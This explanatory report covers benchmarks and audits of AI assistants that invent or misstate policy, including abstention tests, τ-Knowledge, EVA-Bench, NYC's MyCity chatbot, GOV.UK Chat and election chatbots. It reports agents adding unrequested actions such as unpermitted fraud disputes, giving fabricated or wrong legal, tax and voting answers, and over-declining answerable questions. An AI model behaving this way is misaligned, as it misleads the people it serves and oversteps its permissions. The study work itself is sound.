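When the assistant answers 70% of questions, its average error rate is 1.4%, below the 2.5% threshold. But answering 70% is worse than answering 50%, because the 200 extra answers contain six errors, a rate of 3%. The threshold applies to each answer, so a company that looks only at the average will answer too many questions.

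Earlier cases fall at different points on such curves. Amazon's logic checks approved only about one in seven correct answers. The bank's deployed agent answered more conversations than the imitation model and made fewer errors per answer, so its whole curve was probably better than the imitation model's.

Conformal methods use labelled past questions to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the average error rate for new ones. Suppose a company has *n* labelled questions and wants no more than a share *α* of all customers to receive a wrong answer. For each possible threshold, it counts the number *w* of labelled questions the assistant would have answered wrongly. It then picks the lowest threshold for which (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most *α*. With 1,000 questions and a target of 1%, *w* can be at most 9, so the 70% row in the table narrowly fails. With fewer than 99 labelled questions,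 no threshold can meet a 1% target unless the assistant answers nothing.

This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, but the new questions must be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of questions and policies. A new product, a Christmas rush or a changed refund rule can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all subjects, so the assistant could meet a 1% target while getting every question about product exchanges wrong.

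### Passages without the answer

Joren and colleagues used their check to sort 1,452 questions from three public datasets by whether the accompanying passages had enough information to answer them. When the passages didn't, the models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Adding passages also made models abstain less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer.

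The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from the models' training, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore advise against always abstaining when the passages are insufficient. That advice suits general knowledge better than company policy, because little company policy appears in training data and a lucky guess still has no support in the policy.

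In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) at Amazon collected 2,366 questions with passages from the web and from private collections such as company emails and financial filings. Professional annotators, rather than a model, judged that 427 of the questions had no adequate answer in their passages.

GPT-4o did best, declining 31.1% of those 427 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash declined 27.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25.3% and the weakest model, from Mistral, 5.2%. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, rarely made the opposite mistake of declining when they should have answered, with rates between 0.3% and 3.3%.

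PolicyBench is the test closest to a policy assistant's situation. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) built it for *Know Or Not* by turning Singapore government information on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving into 331 separate questions and answers. For each question, they removed its answer from the collection and gave GPT-4o some or all of the rest, so the model had official text on the right subject but not the rule it needed.

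| Instruction | Text supplied | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Cite sources, and say if nothing is relevant | None | 1.8% |
| Cite sources, and say if nothing is relevant | Five closest entries | 40.2% |
| Use only the text supplied, and otherwise abstain | Everything except the answer | 49.2% |
| Use only the text supplied, and otherwise abstain | Five closest entries | 60.7% |

The stricter instruction helped a lot, but GPT-4o still answered 130 of the 331 questions about government rules in the best case. Of those answers, 43 were at least partly right and 87 were mostly wrong, so about a quarter of all the questions got a mostly wrong answer. Foo and colleagues also tried to catch wrong answers with a version of Gemini that could search the web, but it accepted 59% of the mostly wrong ones. The test included no questions that the model should have answered, so it can't show whether the stricter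 instruction also made the model refuse too often.

### Newer models in 2026

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 27 models. Its questions were about Minecraft, a video game chosen because its wiki records when each feature appeared. The models could search the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about features added later. A customer-service assistant is in the same position when a company has launched something that its help pages don't yet mention.

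| Model, after one search | Declined when the answer was missing | Declined when it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 15.6% | 0.1% |

The better models did much better than those in *GaRAGe*, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. They still answered many questions that they should have declined. Suppose a company's policy doesn't cover 50 of every 1,000 questions. An assistant that behaved like Gemini 3 Flash would answer about 14 of those 50 anyway and needlessly hand over about 47 of the other 950 customers. The needless handoffs would cost about $235, while the 14 answers would cost $2,800 if they were all wrong. At those costs, the company should make the assistant more cautious.

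Thakur and colleagues distinguish abstention from premise denial, in which a model denies that the thing asked about exists. When they asked about copper horse armour, a recent addition, one Qwen model said the item didn't exist and therefore gave no protection. A customer-service assistant would make the same mistake if it told a customer "We don't charge a restocking fee" just because the policy didn't mention one. After one search, 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions were premise denials. A company that counts these as abstentions will overrate its assistant.

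A model can also decline and then answer anyway, as in "I can't find a rule on fees, but it's usually 10%". *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, treats such hedged replies as a separate category. A detector that looks only for phrases like "I can't find" would record an abstention and miss the invented fee.

Models became less cautious when they could search more than once. On average they declined 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without any passages and 56.4% after one search, but only 46.4% when they could ask for two more rounds. Accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model correctly declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An assistant might similarly apply the shop's 30-day refund limit to exchanges.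 Each question followed a short story, and removing the story made all ten models more willing to decline. That is worrying for customer service, because customers often explain their situation before they ask.

Larger and newer models did not decline more reliably. *RefusalBench*, which altered questions and passages to create gaps and ambiguities, likewise found no benefit from size or longer reasoning across more than 30 models. In *DeclineCraft*, reasoning with passages raised the share of correct abstentions from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 83.3% to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

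Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. The small model Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it came from, but it also declined 56.4% of the answerable ones. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), even a large Qwen3 model with reasoning declined 12% of the questions it had enough information to answer.

Companies often buy a finished product instead of assembling their own. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three such products, including one from CustomGPT.ai, where they work. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results, using the earlier figures of $5 and $200.

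| Product | Declined when the answer was missing | Declined when it was available | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77.8% | 1.9% | $4.00 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 83.3% | 9.8% | $5.20 |
| Google Gemini | 1.9% | 0.2% | $6.00 |

With only 18 unanswerable questions, the gap between the first two products in the first column could easily be chance. Google's product is clearly different, because it answered in 53 of 54 attempts. Accuracy would not have revealed this, because all three products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct, presumably because the facts were in the model's training data. A company's private rules would not be in that data, so the model could not draw on it to answer questions about them.

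Google's product ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which declined 71.3% of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*. The likeliest explanation is that the Minecraft features were too recent to be in its training data, while these 18 questions concerned older public facts. Whether a model declines therefore depends on its estimate of its own knowledge of the subject as well as on the passages. It may be less likely to decline questions about refunds, since its training data includes thousands of other companies' refund policies.

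### Guessing rates without any documents

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a widely used test of guessing called AA-Omniscience. Models answer factual questions without being given any documents. They gain a point for each correct answer, lose one for each wrong answer and get zero for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

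*AA-Omniscience* (2025) shows how a penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% and scored higher, at about −6.

The leading models still differed greatly in fall 2026. Artificial Analysis published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

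| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

In late 2025, Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it missed, which suggests that a developer can change this behaviour within a year. The comparison is rough because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

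A rate of 59% means that the model guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If it got 80% of the questions right, it would be wrong on about 12% of all questions.

The rates also don't show how often an assistant will misstate a policy. The test supplies no documents, so it measures a model's tendency to guess from memory, and supplying passages can change that tendency greatly. In *DeclineCraft*, Gemini 3 Flash declined 3.7% of the unanswerable questions without passages and 71.3% after one search. Qwen3 30B's rate fell slightly, from 49.0% to 44.7%. A company can get a more relevant figure by repeating the Singapore experiment on its own documents. The invented shop could delete the receipt requirement from a test copy of its policy, ask the assistant whether a refund requires a receipt, and count how often it says that the policy doesn't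 cover this.

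## Tests with simulated customers: τ-Knowledge and EVA-Bench

Most of the checks so far judge one reply at a time, but some errors arise only over a conversation. Suppose a customer of the invented shop says she bought her jacket in the sale, and a few messages later asks how long she has to get a refund. The assistant replies, "30 days, if you have the receipt." A detector that compares this reply with the policy will pass it because the policy supports it, but the rule doesn't apply to her jacket.

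An early mistake can also affect the rest of the conversation. For example, the assistant might tell her that the shop exchanges sale items only within 30 days. She bought the jacket 35 days ago, so she gives up on the exchange and asks the assistant to close her request. Its last reply, "I've closed your request", is true. A company that checks only that reply will miss that the assistant invented the deadline.

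Two tests from 2026 evaluate whole conversations, with a language model playing the customer. τ-Knowledge scores an assistant by the records it leaves behind, while EVA-Bench also has a language-model judge read the conversation.

### τ-Knowledge's simulated bank

In 2024 Sierra, a company that sells customer-service assistants, released τ-bench, a set of simulated tasks at an airline and an online shop. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder setting, an invented bank with 698 linked documents on its products and internal procedures. The assistant starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more only after finding them in the documents. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

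GPT-5.2 plays the customer. It receives a character, a goal and rules about what to say when. In one task, the customer wants to close her credit card because of the annual fee. The agent must check for disputes and replacement cards, pay off the $75 she owes from her checking account, look for earlier attempts to keep her as a customer, and record her reason for leaving. It should then offer to waive the fee for one year, because she has had the card for more than two years. The customer never asks for the waiver but accepts it if the agent offers it.

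At the end, software compares the bank's records with those that a correct conversation would have produced. The table shows how often each model succeeded on the 97 tasks.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Browsing the files by command | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
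| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.5% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |

Giving the models the right documents helped all of them. It had barely helped the referral programme's agent, which had only 12 files to search, so search probably matters more in large collections. Even with the right documents, the best model failed 60% of the time. Putting all 698 documents in the prompt was worse than letting the model search, and GPT-5.2's success rate fell to 11.9%.

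Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failures, then grouped the explanations. The largest group, about 23%, involved inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards. Another 14.5% involved products whose terms affect each other. About 5% came from taking steps in the wrong order, such as opening a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit, when the bank refuses limit increases while a dispute is pending. In about 4%, the agent accepted a customer's false claim, such as that the bank had approved all her disputes.

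Scores have since risen considerably. According to Sierra's later update, *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% when it could choose among the search methods. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the simulated bank, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% as of 1 December 2026, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The gap between first and third is 0.8 percentage points, which is less than one task in 97.

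### Succeeding every time

These averages don't show whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time, so τ-bench and its successors also report pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success per attempt has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of succeeding four times in a row.

That calculation assumes the same chance of success on every task. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, its average is still 90%, but its pass^4 is about 70%. In general, for a given average, pass^4 is higher if the failures are concentrated in a few tasks.

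GPT-5.2's best average in the original test was 25.5%. Its pass^4 was 9.3%, or nine of the 97 tasks, but would have been about 0.4% if every task had been equally hard. GPT-5.2 was therefore reliable on a few tasks and failed some or all of the time on the rest. GPT-5.5 raised pass^4 to 20.6%.

A customer usually asks only once, so her chance of a good result is the average success rate, not pass^4. The stricter pass^4 matters more to the company, which will get the same question from many customers. It can also help the company decide what to automate, because the company could limit the assistant to requests it completes correctly every time in testing.

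### A judge for the whole conversation

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice assistants for the software company ServiceNow. A simulated caller spoke to each assistant in 213 scenarios about flights, hospital staff administration and IT support, with five attempts at each. As in τ-Knowledge, software checked the final records. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged what the team calls faithfulness. It received the conversation, the tool results, the assistant's instructions and the simulated date, and looked for five kinds of violation.

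| Violation | Illustration from the invented shop |
|---|---|
| Made-up input to a tool | The assistant files a refund with a purchase date nobody gave it |
| Misreported tool result | The order record shows an exchange, and the assistant reports a refund |
| Broken or misstated policy | The assistant offers a refund on a sale item |
| Unresolved ambiguity | The customer bought two jackets, and the assistant picks one without asking |
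| Other unsupported information | The assistant gives opening hours that appear in no source |

The judge rates each kind from 3 to 1. A 3 means no problem, a 2 means a minor or ambiguous one, and a 1 means a clear violation that matters, such as misstating a fee the customer could act on. The overall rating is the lowest of the five, and a conversation passes with a 2 or 3. Across all 12 assistants, 24.4% of conversations got a 3, 32.0% got a 2 and 43.5% got a 1, so 56.4% passed.

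The 43.5% is not a rate of policy fabrication, because it includes assistants that skipped a required confirmation or chose the wrong jacket without saying anything false about the rules. A conversation can also pass with a small unsupported detail, even though that detail would fail the strict definition of faithfulness.

To validate the judge, two linguists rated each of 63 conversations that the team had not used to develop the judge. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.836 between the judge and the linguists and 0.740 between the two linguists. On pass or fail alone, the figures were 0.860 and 0.731.

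These values are high, but the linguists saw the verdicts and reasoning of three candidate judges, including Claude's, before rating a conversation. The team found that people struggled to spot subtle errors in long transcripts without this help. The linguists didn't know which model had written which verdict, and they checked the reasoning against the transcript. But they could easily have missed an error that all three models missed, so the agreement probably overstates how well the judge finds errors.

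The next table shows six of the assistants. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Main model in the assistant | Average faithfulness score, from 0 to 1 | Correct final records | Correct records, faithful and clearly spoken | Correct records but failed another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 17% of correct endings |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | 37.4% | 23.4% | 37% |
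| Gemini 3 Flash, ElevenLabs system | 0.46 | 73.6% | 49.0% | 33% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.36 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.24 | 47.3% | 29.2% | 38% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 0.13 | 34.5% | 16.3% | 53% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the right final records most often, but more than a third of the conversations where it did so failed another check. Most of these were probably faithfulness failures, since the assistant's speech was almost perfect. A company choosing by final records alone would have preferred it to the GPT-5.4 assistant, which was much more faithful.

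Part of GPT-5.4's lead may come from conversations that broke off early. Its assistant completed only 66% of its conversations, and an assistant that stops responding has fewer chances to break a rule. Similarly, the judge found policy violations in 48% of all the Claude Haiku assistant's conversations, but in 63% of those it completed.

### When the records are right and the customer is misinformed

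The fee waiver in τ-Knowledge shows how the two methods can give different results. Suppose the agent follows the whole procedure and records a waiver that ends after one year, as the policy requires, but then tells the customer, "We'll renew the waiver automatically every year."

The records match the expected ones, so the attempt counts as a success. A judge like EVA-Bench's would find no support for the promise in the policy and would probably rate the conversation 1, because the customer might keep the card and then owe a fee she didn't expect. If the judge overlooked the promise, neither method would catch the error.

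An agent can also leave the final records wrong even if everything it told the customer was true. Sierra found that many models complete the expected actions and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

Assistants appear to misinform customers often, even when they leave the records correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge τ-bench conversations by three models. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, such as a misstated rule, a made-up price or a forbidden action. In the online shop, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when conversations with violations no longer counted as successes, and its pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%. Mistral Large 3 led Kimi K2 Thinking by 68% to 61% before this change but trailed it by 16%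 to 27% afterward.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the judge flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Some false alarms came from differences in wording, such as an agent writing "forfeited" where the policy had "non-refundable". Nobody checked the successes the judge passed, so its miss rate is unknown.

### What simulated customers leave out

A simulated customer can get the facts right and still be unlike a real one. Shi and colleagues found errors serious enough to spoil the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks.

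The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Simulated customers were more polite than people, gave more details at once and rarely got angry. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. A person might begin with "Hi, I need help with a return", while a simulated customer gives a name, email address and order number.

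This difference probably matters for invented rules too, although Zhou and colleagues didn't measure them. Unwarranted assumptions were part of the largest group of failures in τ-Knowledge, and an agent has less to assume when the customer volunteers everything. Real customers also press for exceptions or insist that somebody promised them one, which may lead an agent to agree.

Results also depend on which model simulates the customer and which people it stands in for. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and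 Indian English.

EVA-Bench repeats a conversation if the simulated caller departs from its script. This happened in 12% of attempts across four assistants, most often because the caller hung up too early. Repeating these attempts makes the comparison between assistants fairer, but real callers hang up early too. The simulated callers also don't deliberately interrupt.

Tests with human participants also have limits. Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing a role, and they often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They judged 33% of its successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of its failures to be successful. Their ratings can't replace a faithfulness check, because a customer who believes a rule the assistant invented may still be satisfied.

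### From hard tasks to ordinary questions

Success on τ-Knowledge depends on the records, so a success rate of 51% doesn't show how often the assistant misinforms customers. An agent can fail by forgetting to record a reason, and it can succeed while misstating a rule. Only two of the 97 tasks were designed to check that agents don't make things up when information is missing, and the score for those also depends on the records.

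Cao and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of task failures and misstated rules.

| Model | Shop: task failed | Shop: rule misstated | Airline: task failed | Airline: rule misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 17% | 40% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 39% | 20% | 52% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32% | 34% | 60% | 51% |

GPT-5 failed about twice as often in the airline tests as in the shop tests, but it misstated the rules less often. Mistral did both more often in the airline tests. A company therefore can't use a model's failure rate to estimate how often it misstates the rules, or the reverse.

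The misstatement rates are more relevant, but they are per conversation rather than per reply. GPT-5's airline conversations had about five customer messages each. If each of five replies had the same independent chance of misstating a rule, 12% per conversation would correspond to about 2.5% per reply. That is higher than the 0.6% that reviewers found in the referral agent's live answers, but the agents, rules and reviewers all differed, so harder tasks may not be the only reason for the gap.

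Ordinary traffic also contains many simple questions, such as how long a refund takes, that need one document and no change to the records. An assistant might answer nearly all of them correctly and still fail most of τ-Knowledge. It might also complete complicated tasks well but invent a fee when the policy doesn't mention one. To measure how often its own assistant follows policy, a company has to check a random sample of real conversations from beginning to end. Simulated customers are more useful before launch, for comparing two versions of an assistant on the same requests and for testing situations too rare to appear in a sample.

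## Public information assistants tested against official rules

Anyone can question a public assistant and, when the rules are also public, check its answers, though only the organisation running the assistant can take a random sample of its real conversations. Reporters, auditors, tax specialists and researchers have run such checks on New York City's chatbot for businesses, the British government's GOV.UK Chat, and the general chatbots available to Americans before the November 2026 midterm elections. New York and the British government also published their own accuracy figures, and in both cases outsiders got worse results.

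### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in fall 2023 to tell business owners about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages, according to THE CITY (2024), a local news site. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY published chatbot answers that would have led businesses to break the law. Quartz compares the answer on rental assistance with the city's rule, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) covers the others.

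| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants on rental assistance | Landlords don't have to accept them | Refusing them has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions |
| Tips | Employers can take a cut | Employers can't |
| Cash | Businesses can refuse it | A 2020 city law says otherwise |

The city's own website contradicted the first answer, so a detector that had the right page could have caught it.

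The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors and argued that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. The city added a warning not to treat the replies as legal advice, improved some of them, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

The reporters' examples showed which rules the chatbot got wrong, but not how often it was wrong. The New York City Comptroller published figures on this in December 2025, in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. The auditors and the technology office, which ran the chatbot, drew very different conclusions from the same weekly reports.

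| | Technology office | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 95% to 99% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of the 70 ratings |
| Inconsistent answers | None recorded in August 2025 | Found when they repeated questions |

The accuracy figures differ because the office divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded", while the auditors divided by the number of questions users had asked. If users ask 1,000 questions, the office records 920, and 890 of those get accurate answers, the office's method gives 97% and the auditors' gives 89%. The auditors' method in effect counts every unrecorded question as a failure, so the true rate could lie between the two. The office also left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement", which probably made its rate look better.

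The two feedback figures seem to come from the same 50 negative ratings. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. That is about 2.3% of all questions, but using this figure as the dissatisfaction rate assumes everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. It is also 71% of the rated answers, but people who rate answers may be less satisfied than other users. Neither figure measures accuracy, since a satisfied user may have been misinformed.

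The technology office also reported almost no hallucinations, which it defined broadly as any false or fabricated responses, including those that used material from outside the official pages. If that count was right, most of the inaccurate responses must have been other kinds of failure, such as refusals. The office's review fits this explanation. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions that the review listed as ones it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was.

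Refusals also depended on chance and wording. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It couldn't help with a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could once the auditors moved "kid" to the end. The auditors worried that such failures would most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

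The auditors mixed routine questions with ones that the press had reported as producing bad answers. They published no error rate and cautioned against applying the results to all of the chatbot's answers. They recommended structured testing to find more faults. The office disagreed, saying it already did this, but the only evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

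### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it, runs it and measured its accuracy, so the official figures are self-reported.

GDS first tried the assistant with invited members of the public in late 2023. Experts compared its answers with the pages it had retrieved (Government Digital Service, 2024). The answers were less accurate than GDS wanted, and GDS admitted to "a few cases of hallucination", according to GPSJ, a public-sector magazine.

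Two larger pilots followed. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives their size.

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope |

Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, rating one accurate only if it met all the standards of the published guidance. GDS says many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question, so the remaining 10% is not a fabrication rate. The pilot results don't include a fabrication rate.

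The assistant also answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of all in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12% got none.

Some of the rise from 76% to 90% may come from a change in the questions. When the earlier pilot began, GDS was looking for people who used the site to run a business, according to Government Digital Service (2024), whereas the later one took place among users of a general government app. But GDS also changed the assistant a great deal, as Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains:

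- Filters now favour authoritative, current pages before the search begins, and a weighting scheme ranks document types after it.
- A routing step separates greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions.
- The assistant asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous. In the website pilot, some users whose questions were unclear had received no answer at all.
- If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page.
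- A second model call checks each answer before the user sees it.

GDS doesn't report how much each change contributed, but it rules out repairs aimed at single questions because the site has far too many pages for that. Aesthetify made this kind of repair when it added a word filter after the complaint about its doctors' titles.

The assistant went live in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026, and GDS announced it on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and that its performance matched the pilot's. It gives no new accuracy figure, so 90% is still the latest. The official app page, Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), still listed the assistant in August 2026.

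Outsiders began testing it almost at once. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked it a series of common tax questions (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The assistant correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest would not by itself require a tax return. But it wrongly told the testers that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, the tax on an asset's rise in value. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at the market price, so the giver could owe a large sum.

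Other answers left out a condition. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, the assistant began with a plain "No". The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so a person with other income might have to repay. The assistant later suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed that. The consumer group Which? found similar gaps in an answer about rental income, which didn't explain that a landlord must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. When Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax, it got only refusals, because GDS designed the assistant not to give advice.

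The Times asked the assistant what would happen to a parent's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. According to Public Sector Network, the assistant replied that the parent would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. But parents with an adjusted net income above £100,000 are ineligible. The parent in the question might just qualify, but would probably lose the benefit without warning after their next pay rise.

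LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, though it published no figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its result and GDS's could both be right, because tax may be one of the assistant's weaker subjects. A high average can also include some very bad answers. When the Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested general chatbots on questions about government services, most answers were accurate, but every model gave some that were badly wrong.

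### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

The next test differs from the others because it covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no fixed policy source. They answer from training data, web search results, or both, so a tester can check whether an answer matches the official rules but not whether it is faithful to its source. The error rate for such a chatbot therefore includes errors caused by outdated web pages and outdated training data, as well as invented rules.

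Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit, commissioned the test from the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. The testers put common voter questions about 63 closely fought races to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that they had collected 151,872 answers by late October. That total includes answers about candidates, which the error rate for voting rules excludes.

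McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. The other 8% were wrong or outdated in less harmful ways.

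The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If the testers collected equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so the overall rate of 14% describes none of the products well. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving early dates because people who rely on them could miss the deadline.

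Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. IFPG had done part of its research through Claude's developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active there. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's responses there with those on the website and found them similar.

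The objection is reasonable in principle, because a chatbot on a website combines a model with the company's instructions and tools, and the developer interface may provide the model without some of these. The organisers of an earlier test acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that answers from developer interfaces don't always match those from the websites. In that test, held in January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts assessed five models. A majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message.

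But Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been missing, not that the website would have given the right deadlines. IFPG's comparison is evidence against a large effect, although IFPG did it internally. Publishing both sets of answers to the same questions, asked on the same day, would show how large the effect is and whether the ranking is fair. A product tested without its usual instructions or search could look worse than one tested as the public sees it.

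### What testers and operators can each see

An outside tester sees the answers, while an operator can also see how the assistant produced them and what people normally ask.

| | Outside tester | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes | Yes |
| Passages given to the model | Usually only the links shown to users | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Sometimes | Yes |
| Questions from real users | No | Yes |

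LITRG could establish that the answer about the gift to a sister was wrong, but not why. The search may have missed the right page, the model may have drawn the wrong answer from it, or the guidance may not cover the case clearly. The Government Digital Service (GDS) could find out, because it stores questions, answers and the model's individual responses for 12 months, according to its transparency record, *DSIT*. But outsiders can't repeat GDS's measurement, because its test questions and ideal answers aren't public.

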